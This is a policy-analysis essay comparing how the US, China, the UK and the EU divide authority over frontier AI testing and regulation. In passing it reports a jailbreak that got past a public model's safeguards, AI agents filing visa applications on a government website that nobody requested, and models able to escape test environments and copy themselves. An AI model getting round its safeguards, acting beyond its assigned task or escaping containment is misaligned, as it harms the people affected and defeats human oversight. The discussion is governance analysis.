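On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used another legal power when it sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards intended to make it suitable for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security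 concern.

Export law can apply to people inside the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California much like sending it abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to separate its users by nationality.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that would give a user abilities close to those of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

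A ban on foreigners is poorly suited to this danger because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the directive would have allowed him access. Commerce used the law it had, which covers exports.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. The restriction lasted 18 days counting to the lifting of the controls, or 19 counting to Fable's return, which is De Mooy's figure. The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* reports that in return Anthropic offered stronger safeguards and continued cooperation on testing, standards and threat reporting.

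None of this formally contradicted the order's ban on licensing, because the ban limits only how officials may interpret section 3, and a later clause preserves every department's statutory powers. The order therefore excluded Commerce from deciding which models are dangerous but left it with the only power that had been used to take a dangerous model off the market.

Commerce also had the government's best testers, but it is not clear that the department used them. The warning came from a company, and Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the restrictions. CAISI and the officials who control exports answer to the same secretary, so expertise and authority can remain separate even within one department.

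The White House treated OpenAI more gently that month, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, though no law required it to. De Mooy reports that the restricted release lasted two weeks and covered about 100 organisations, and found no published criteria for choosing them. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not like "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

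The difference in treatment may simply reflect timing. Fable was already available to customers when the jailbreak came to light, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, so a request was enough. But Anthropic was also in a long dispute with part of the government, and outsiders had no published standard for judging whether this had affected the decision.

### One company, several government policies

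That dispute began at the Pentagon in March 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude model for surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the designation bars defence contractors from using the company's technology. Anthropic sued to overturn it, and the case was still open when Trump signed the June order.

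Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models. By May the NSA was testing Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The NNSA had been working with Anthropic for two years, and Bessent had helped restart talks between the White House and the company. The June order also directed the cybersecurity agency to help federal agencies, states, and operators of hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered frontier models "where appropriate", and Mythos was then the most obvious candidate.

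These positions are partly consistent, since an agency may want to know what a model can do to its networks and still not want contractors to depend on the company that makes it. It is less clear what a defence contractor that runs part of a power grid should do if one department forbids it to use the model while another is trying to arrange access. Someone at the centre of government needed to settle that conflict, and no public document shows that anyone did.

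Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials who help choose trusted partners could use that role against companies that quarrel with the administration. Anthropic's experience during the year makes this worry reasonable, but it does not show that anyone used the process this way.

### What falls outside the process

Section 3 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so its threshold would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a dangerous biological virus.

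Suppose a company with no government agreements finished such a model in 2027. The NSA would not designate it as covered. CAISI has the skills to test for biological and chemical dangers, but it could only ask for access. The Energy Department's main experience is with nuclear risks. Commerce could use export controls again if someone told it which risks to address. This leaves a gap, because several agencies could do something useful but none would have a duty to act.

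The process is even less suited to *loss of control*, meaning that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. The review starts shortly before release, but a system can cause trouble while its developer is still testing it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. Even a perfect review in the month before release could not have prevented this, and a test of hacking ability would not necessarily reveal that a system tends to fill in government forms without being asked.

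The September accord partly addresses this, but leaves the work to the companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls against biological and chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems. CNA reports that in December they agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asks what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators.

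Foreign models are another omission. A Chinese developer has no reason to give a model to the NSA, and if it publishes the model for anyone to download, American officials cannot delay the release. CAISI's reports on Chinese models at least help defenders know what to expect.

### The administration's reply

The administration denies that its agencies are divided. Before the executive order was issued, a White House official dismissed reports about the NSA's role as speculation and said that any announcement would "come directly from the president", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order calls for departments to coordinate. When the Commerce Department cleared Fable, Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government".

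Some evidence supports this view. Three departments and several White House offices finished a technically difficult framework on time, although the administration has missed easier deadlines. CAISI also runs a joint testing group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, whose members come from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and other agencies. In December, officials gave the companies a single government assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat.

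Lutnick's phrase can also support the critics, since it implies that some of the 18 days were spent getting agencies to agree. The Fable case came after the president had made his decision. Before deciding, a president is entitled to let his advisers argue, and a few weeks of argument over a new kind of risk would be healthy. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still calling the strategy "ad-hoc" in August.

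Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has since said that Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". He said that when the visa applications came to light, officials immediately told Anthropic to help those affected repair their systems. This was a quick, coordinated response, but Clayton was describing a request, not the use of an enforcement power like a police officer's power to make arrests.

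### Was fragmentation the cause?

Perhaps Trump did not want binding rules. He postponed the May order himself after a call from someone who no longer worked for him, and one source told reporters that he "just hates regulation". Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that a voluntary scheme is the most this administration will accept, and the September accord fits that view. If they are right, the order would have been voluntary even if the agencies had agreed on everything.

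The export ban does not fit this explanation well, because a president who opposed all compulsion would not have allowed his commerce secretary to shut down the country's most advanced public model over a jailbreak. He seems instead to have opposed standing rules, which tell companies what to expect and also limit what officials may do. Case-by-case decisions leave him free to be strict in June and relaxed in September. This preference explains the voluntary process and probably much of the secrecy. It does not explain why the order left NIST out of those the NSA must consult. That omission seems to result from the turf battle.

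Perhaps nobody knows how to test frontier models well enough to write rules for them. Semafor argues that the secret framework has nothing to conceal yet, because safety testing is about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, cited by the Associated Press, says there is still no standard process for testing how AI agents behave in real settings. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

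Even the simplest measure, the amount of computation used in training, has problems. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and EU law uses 10²⁵. De Mooy points out that such thresholds become less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that needs a quarter as many, which would fall below the American threshold. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous skills with little extra computation.

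Immature science is a good explanation for the lack of any official test for loss of control, but a weaker one for other risks. NNSA has been testing for nuclear dangers since 2024, and CAISI's agreements with developers in May covered biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as hacking. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that companies used to guide the government through each test, and that agencies now felt ready to examine a model on their own. Publishing the date on which a framework takes effect also does not depend on mature science.

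Divided authority looks most like the cause in the case of biological risk, which the order left for later. The government had people who could test for it, but the order gave the leading roles to agencies that defend networks. The national cyber director's office also had a large part in the drafting, and officials tend to write rules for the dangers they know. But Mythos had caused widespread alarm about hacking in particular, so a single well-informed agency might also have put hacking first.

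If one agency had held CAISI's testers, the NSA's secrets and Commerce's power over exports in May 2026, and had answered to the same president, the process would almost certainly still have been voluntary. The agency might well have included biology. It could also have checked Amazon's report about Fable with its own staff before switching anything off, but it would have been no better at testing for loss of control.

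Clayton is considering mandatory incident reporting, and his recommendations are due in early 2027. He speaks for a group that includes most of the quarrelling agencies, and companies can report break-ins without any advance in the science of testing. If he recommends a legal duty to report and Trump declines to ask Congress for one, the most plausible explanation will therefore be the president's dislike of rules.

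## Party command and ministerial rivalry in China

Congress, the courts and AI companies can all limit what an American president does about frontier models, so it is hard to tell how much divided agencies hinder US policy. China's leaders face far fewer such limits. The Communist Party chooses the ministers and controls the courts, and no Chinese AI company could openly defy it for long. If a stronger hierarchy prevents fragmentation, Chinese ministries should coordinate on AI much better than American agencies do.

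Party command helps China coordinate AI safety policy in some ways, especially when speed matters. But China has no single body that both understands frontier models and can restrict them, and Asia Society calls its AI governance "fragmented by design".

### Ministries that cannot give each other orders

This condition is usually called *fragmented authoritarianism*. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed the idea in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions. They found that China's top leaders had great power, but that many ministries and provinces shared the authority just below them.

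Every Chinese public body has a bureaucratic rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so the water ministry cannot order a province to accept a dam. It can bargain, perhaps by offering a lower dam or more money for resettlement. If that fails, the two can ask a common superior to decide, usually someone near the very top.

One of the book's cases is the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze. Mao Zedong liked the idea in the 1950s, but the legislature did not approve the dam until 1992. Downstream provinces wanted flood protection, upstream Sichuan stood to lose land, and the ministries for water and electric power disagreed. Money shortages and engineering doubts also held up the project, so bargaining explains only part of the delay.

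*Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha 2009) extended the account of bargaining between ministries to include journalists, activists and officials from weaker agencies, who had learned to use the ministries' disagreements to change policy. In 2004, after such a campaign, Premier Wen Jiabao suspended a plan for 13 dams on the Nu River.

The top leaders can end any such dispute, but they have limited time. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 disputes arise each year and the ministries can settle 80 percent of them by bargaining. If the leaders take up 20 at random, the ministries settle 144 of the other 180, and 36 remain stuck. If the leaders double their effort and take up 40 at random, 32 remain stuck. But if someone sends them only the 40 disputes that bargaining cannot settle, the same effort resolves them all.

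### Party bodies above the ministries

The party has used *leading small groups* since the 1950s, partly to settle disputes between agencies. Each is a committee of senior officials from several bodies, with a chair who outranks them and can decide what they cannot settle themselves. An office inside one of the member agencies prepares the papers. A *central party commission* does similar work but is more permanent. In 2018 the party turned four of its leading groups, including the one on cyberspace, into commissions.

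Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven people who run the party, chair the two Chinese commissions most concerned with AI. Their seniority makes these commissions stronger than most American councils, including Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force.

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission directs policy on the internet, data and cybersecurity. Xi Jinping used to chair it, but his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit. The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party revived in 2023, sets the direction of national research and helps coordinate large state programmes in AI and semiconductors. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang chairs it.

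Each commission's office is an agency with its own interests. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, serves as the office of the cyberspace commission, and the science ministry serves as the office of the science and technology commission. If the CAC and the industry ministry disagree about how to test a model, CAC officials probably brief the cyberspace commission on the dispute.

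Each commission also covers only part of AI. If the CAC and the science ministry disagree, they can take the dispute to Cai and Ding. But Cai ranks fifth in the party and Ding sixth, neither runs the other's commission, and only Xi can overrule both. The commissions therefore settle many disputes among ministries but pass some of the hardest to a few people of nearly equal rank.

Xi may prefer to keep responsibility for AI divided. Asia Society thinks that since the 2022 party congress he has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders rather than put all of AI under one of them. A leader who relied on a single chain of command would hear about AI mostly from the person at the top of it, so even a powerful leader can have reason to keep authority divided. The U.S. Congress sometimes splits a task between two agencies for a similar reason.

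### Who handles AI

The table draws on Sheehan and Asia Society. Despite its name, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is a government planning ministry, not a party commission.

| Body | Main work on AI | Leader or party commission above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Writes and enforces binding rules; registers public AI services and requires tests | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Cai Qi) |
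| NDRC | Planning and funding; coordinates AI policy across ministries | Ding Xuexiang formally; Vice Premier He Lifeng through personal ties |
| Industry ministry | Industrial uses and technical standards | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Science ministry | Research funding and long-term strategy | Central Science and Technology Commission (Ding Xuexiang) |
| Public security ministry | Cybercrime and network security | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission |
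| State security ministry | Intelligence; helps test for cyber vulnerabilities | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission |
| Foreign ministry | Talks with other governments | Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

The balance among these bodies has shifted with the leadership's confidence in China's technology. A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, describes a cycle in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it for the sake of growth when they feel behind. The science ministry led from 2017, when China wanted to catch up. The CAC took over around 2020, when leaders thought China largely had caught up. After ChatGPT showed that it hadn't, they turned to the NDRC.

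The NDRC also gained at the CAC's expense in 2023, when the government created a National Data Administration under the NDRC to get more economic use out of data. The CAC had previously led on data, mainly by restricting its use. The new body's first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan suggests may have been a political compromise.

### One rule, from April to July 2023

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published its own draft rule on generative AI. The final version came out 90 days later in the name of seven bodies. Sun and Zeng compare the two texts article by article in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) adds that the final version dropped the draft's requirement to verify users' identity.

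| Subject | CAC draft, April | Joint version, July |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Scope | Services for "the public", undefined | Leaves out organisations that offer nothing to the public in China |
| Illegal output | Stop it from recurring within three months | Stop it, remove it and report it |
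| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling of users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination | Suspension, plus any penalties in older laws |

The first change made the duty achievable, since no company that trains a model on the internet could have guaranteed accurate data. The joint version also added articles on encouraging the industry and gave much of that work to bodies other than the CAC. But it was stricter in places. Inspectors could demand the training data and algorithms themselves rather than descriptions of them, and the rule now covered foreign services that people in China could use.

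It is less clear who brought about the changes. Scholars held roundtables and published objections. Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, lobbied quietly, and research institutes linked to the industry ministry commented on the draft. But China's leaders had their own reasons to relent, since youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent that June. They may have set the direction and left the ministries to bargain over the wording.

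The order of signatures on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The Carnegie Endowment treats the order as a measure of influence, and notes that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) signed second, just after the Cyberspace Administration (CAC). But after the CAC, the signatories appear in the order in which the government customarily lists its departments: the NDRC, education, science, industry, public security and broadcasting.

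The NDRC's decision to sign at all is more significant, because it did not sign the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, or the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content. Its influence may therefore depend on how much a rule affects the economy.

The CAC adopted the measures at a meeting on 23 May, 13 days after public comments closed, but did not publish them for another 48 days. Getting six other bodies to agree may have taken much of that time, which was about half of the whole process. Even so, The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the process "unusually quick".

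The CAC gave up some of its text but kept its main power, which is to register and test AI services before the public can use them. By early September, 11 companies had reportedly received approval.

### A safety institute made of other institutes

These tests mostly concerned politics. The CAC checked whether a chatbot would repeat forbidden opinions about Taiwan, not whether it could help someone make a virus. Britain and the United States had set up institutes in 2023 to look for dangers of that latter kind, and in 2024 some Chinese experts began to press for a similar institute in China.

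According to Sheehan, international contacts had told China that it would need an AI safety institute even to be considered for a new network of them. Agencies then competed to own it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutes, and several websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the outcome through dozens of interviews.

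The result, launched in Paris in February 2025, was the China AI Safety and Development Association. It brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and his co-authors think this design spared the government from choosing one of them over the others. The name is also a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

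No public document gives the association the power to demand a model from a developer, delay a release or set a binding standard. In 2025 its website existed only in English, and it had no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 staff. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs the association, but its exact place in the state remains unclear. As of July 2026 the association still did not test models itself, according to Asia Society.

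Several members do. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published tests of Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks, using software from the British institute. But the laboratory cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. The CAC can block a public service, but it has spent most of its time on political content. China therefore has its own gap between expertise and authority. According to Asia Society, Chinese testers also do not seem to have CAISI's close ties with AI companies or its links to security agencies.

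Voluntary promises have not filled the gap. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. The alliance relaunched a slightly broader version in July 2025, but DeepSeek, the best-known of the original signatories, did not join.

A second expert network has since appeared. Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing and is one of the association's leaders, also co-leads the World Internet Conference programme behind the 24-country assessment by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Two other association leaders, Xue Lan and Wei Kai, contributed to it. The CAC hosts that conference, while Sheehan's contacts told him that the association comes under the NDRC. Each agency may want its own channel to the same experts, or the field may just be so small that the same people join every group.

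Rivalry can explain why the institute became a network, but not fully why the network is so weak. The leadership could have funded the network without favoring one of the rivals. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it mostly to take part in discussions abroad, when its priority at home was growth.

### Frontier rules from several directions

Since then, the CAC has paid more attention to dangers other than forbidden opinions. In September 2025 a standards committee and an emergency-response centre under its guidance issued a framework that covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry published a joint policy on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from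 improper behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national standard for agents.

Five months later, other ministries began writing rules for frontier models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, a company would need a licence to send a model abroad if it had two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. But according to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the parameter test would apply only to models trained on sensitive data.

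The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at escaping test environments and copying itself, but it would not stop a company from running such a system in China. The risk from domestic use falls under the policy on agents, which different ministries wrote. The commerce ministry also acted before the rule was final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, which no earlier revision of the list had required.

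In November the National Data Administration issued its own draft on data for AI. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the draft would also require AI companies to avoid generating content that endangers national security and to handle users' complaints. The CAC's 2023 measures already cover both subjects. Companies that took reasonable precautions could face less liability under the draft, but they would not know whether the CAC considered the same precautions reasonable.

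A single AI law could settle who is in charge. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work on one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). By December 2026, China still had no such law and no consensus that it needed one, according to Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026). The Supreme People's Court had meanwhile issued 24 articles on how judges should apply existing law. Ministries that would lose powers have a reason to resist a single law, but leaders may also have thought it would burden the industry, which is how the Carnegie Endowment explains the early delay.

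### Whom to call in Beijing

Foreign governments run into these divisions when they look for counterparts. Sheehan recommends a different one for almost every subject: the CAC for testing, the science ministry for where the technology is heading, the foreign ministry for international agreements, and the NDRC for AI policy as a whole. He also finds that the officials with the most power often have the least experience or interest in dealing with foreigners.

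In 2024 the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side at the Geneva talks. It could not speak for the CAC or the security ministries and lacked the rank to make them carry out an agreement. The new dialogue comes under the trade negotiations, where He Lifeng's counterpart is Scott Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. He Lifeng outranks the ministers and once ran the NDRC, so he can get more done at home than a diplomat can, but the CAC and the security ministries report to other leaders.

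The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue is to cover testing methods and a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital, a 2025 rule would probably require the company to tell its provincial cyberspace office within four hours, provided the incident were large enough. It is unclear how the news would get from there to He's office, or whether the state security ministry would want to examine it first.

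### What outsiders can see

Much of this account depends on guesswork about private arguments. Sheehan calls parts of his map informed speculation. The leadership never announced that the NDRC would coordinate AI policy, and Sheehan could not confirm a claim that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group to do so. The Carnegie Endowment and the Asia Society rely on many of the same kinds of evidence, such as published rules, job titles and conversations with insiders, so their matching accounts of the rivalry are not fully independent.

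Published texts also leave out the most important disputes. Outsiders could compare the two versions of the 2023 rule because the CAC had asked for comments on the first. If a ministry blocks a proposal before it is published, outsiders have nothing to compare. This secrecy could also hide cooperation, since agreements that officials reach by telephone leave no public record.

### When Beijing decides

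Fragmentation may also matter less than these disputes suggest, because China carries out central priorities quickly once they are set. The main Chinese AI platforms had their measures in place when the labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese-language review of that year's rules. During a national campaign against the misuse of AI, the Shanghai branch of the CAC got platforms to remove or block more than 820,000 items and take down over 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. In September 2025, American agencies were still filing compliance plans about their own software.

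The government also moves quickly to promote AI. Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* reports that under the AI Plus initiative, the government wants more than 70 percent penetration of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. Liaoning province responded with its own target of a local AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials can impose controls just as quickly, without publishing a rule. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, officials in its home province reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet its managers, and some employees gave up their passports.

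This is consistent with Lieberthal and Oksenberg's theory, which allows for fast action once the top leaders have decided and remain interested. The theory predicts trouble where the leaders have not decided or have conflicting goals. Labelling required little cooperation from rival ministries, and the platforms had good reason to obey a regulator that could suspend them.

The figures also measure activity more than results. A count of deleted posts does not show how many harmful ones remained, and a province can announce an AI target even if nobody uses the software. Local officials compete for promotion, so they benefit from projects their superiors can see. An official in Liaoning can expect credit for a new AI factory, but probably much less for proving that a local company's best model can escape from its test environment.

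## Independent regulators in the United Kingdom and divided enforcement in the European Union

China's internet regulator takes orders from the leaders who set AI policy. In Britain and the European Union, the law limits leaders' control over many of the bodies that deal with AI. A British minister who thinks the data-protection regulator is too slow on AI cannot order it to act faster, and the European Commission cannot choose which Austrian authority will enforce the EU's AI law there.

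### What independence protects

*Regulatory independence* means that the law protects a regulator's decisions, leadership or funding from the government of the day. A regulator may have one of these protections and lack another. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collects fees from the firms it supervises, so ministers cannot easily cut its funding. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, chooses which employers to investigate but depends on a government grant. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the monarch could remove the head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, only if both Houses of Parliament asked.

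A regulator's decisions can also be affected when its leaders are easy to replace. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Marcus Bokkerink, with a former head of Amazon's British business, because they wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth. Staff could then guess which decisions would please ministers, although ministers still had no power to decide a merger case. *Trump v. Slaughter* gave American presidents similar influence over most commissions.

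The EU's Court of Justice has taken a strict view of this problem. In 2010 it ruled against Germany because state governments could scrutinise the decisions of some data-protection authorities. The court objected to the risk that an authority might comply in advance with its overseers' wishes, and did not require proof that a government had interfered. This reasoning is very close to Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

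Because the ICO is independent, a minister cannot tell it to drop a case against an AI company that is about to open a data centre, or to make unsafe hiring software its top priority. The government can still change the law, choose the next chair or write a letter. In December 2024 Prime Minister Keir Starmer and two colleagues wrote to Britain's main regulators asking for ideas to promote growth, but the regulators were not legally required to send any.

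### Five principles and a dozen regulators

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published a white paper on AI that proposed no new regulator or law. Existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The medicines regulator would work out what "safe" meant for diagnostic software, and the Financial Conduct Authority what "fair" meant for loans.

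A dozen independent regulators could easily interpret "fair" differently. The white paper therefore promised a *central function*, a government team that would watch for risks that crossed sectors, check whether the principles were working and help regulators apply them consistently. The government put the team in its technology department, where it could advise the regulators but not overrule them. The white paper also suggested a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which would have given the team's advice more weight, but ministers deferred it.

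In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their approaches to AI by 30 April. It asked each to describe the risks in its field, its staff's skills and its plans for the next year. About a dozen did so. That is a better response than the White House got to its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The British request went to particular bodies and set out what they should publish and by when.

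Most of the replies described powers the regulators already had. The FCA matched the five principles to its existing rules, and the ICO said the principles closely resembled data-protection law. The EHRC, however, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, which limited what it could do about AI. The replies show that the regulators complied by producing a document, but not whether they had used their powers over AI.

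Lack of funding has remained the regulators' main complaint. In 2024 the government offered them £10 million to build their skills. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reports another £2.7 million in September 2025. If 13 regulators shared the second sum equally, each would get about £208,000, perhaps enough to employ two or three specialists for a year.

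Several UK regulators do work relating to AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The article covers a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. The transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) shows that the witnesses came from the Information Commissioner's Office, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and Ofcom, the communications regulator. They wanted more money and closer cooperation, and warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. Regulators have an interest in saying this, but the EHRC's frozen budget supports their case.

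### Cooperation and testing without orders

Some British regulators already cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary body that the ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority set up in 2020. The FCA joined the following year. The four compare plans, do joint research and have tried out a shared advice service for companies whose products several of them regulate. No member can outvote another, and each keeps its own cases. Because ministers do not run the forum, members can coordinate without giving up their independence.

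The forum also has only four members, and the EHRC is not one of them, although discrimination is among the most likely harms from software that makes decisions about people. The EHRC and the forum can still sign agreements, but the EHRC has to arrange separately the cooperation that members get by attending.

Expertise on frontier models is in a separate body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. AISI is part of the technology department, so ministers can direct it. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it needs the developer's agreement to test a model that isn't yet public. No statute lets it demand access to a model, delay a release or order a developer to fix a problem.

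Britain therefore also has a gap between expertise and authority. If AISI found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the minister could not lawfully stop the release either. The Health and Safety Executive regulates laboratories that modify viruses, and Ofcom regulates online services that carry illegal content, but probably neither could hold back a model because of what someone might learn from it.

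### The missing bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness complained that the promised bill was late and would probably be narrow. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", so it would exclude systems such as ChatGPT.

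In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the government relied on AISI, on a growing industry of private companies that check AI systems, and on "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. The last of these restates the 2023 plan, under which regulators deal with AI where people use it, such as in a hospital or a bank, but do not regulate the laboratory that made it.

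Lord Harper, who was a minister in the government that wrote the plan, defended it in a House of Lords debate in June, backing common principles and opposing a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted regulators to balance the principles against their existing duties on growth and innovation. Those duties are one of the few ways Parliament has told independent regulators what to consider while leaving the decisions to them.

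Pressure for stronger oversight grew in September. MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) describes a proposal by the Open Rights Group, backed by three lawmakers, for a watchdog independent of government and industry. The watchdog would answer to Parliament and could require audits and block the use of AI systems, including by public bodies. Independence from government matters here because a regulator controlled by a minister would be poorly placed to block software used by that minister's department.

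The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier models. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but it cannot make the government introduce a bill. According to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the committee's inquiry examined what regulation might be needed to protect human rights. The frontier bill Labour had promised addressed a different problem, so ministers could meet either demand without meeting the other.

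### How the EU divides enforcement

The EU does have a comprehensive law, the AI Act of 2024, but it divides enforcement, mainly according to whether the rules cover models or systems. A *general-purpose model* can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A *system* is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a program for grading exams. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to its AI Office.

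| What the company makes or runs | Who enforces the AI Act against it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system using the company's own general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| A system inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Most other systems | National authorities |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

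The AI Office is not an independent regulator. Digital Magazin's *EU-AI-Office* describes it as a structure within the Commission, and the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, treat the two as the same body. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which protects the office from national governments, but no comparable rule protects its staff from the commissioners. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicts that the new powers will add to existing tension with American AI companies. A commissioner worried about tariffs might want to delay a fine by a few months.

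Each member state must name at least two kinds of authority (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A *notifying authority* approves the private bodies that certify AI products. A *market surveillance authority* checks products on sale, acts against unsafe ones, and serves as the country's single point of contact. The AI Act requires these authorities to work independently and impartially, a weaker demand than the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data-protection authorities.

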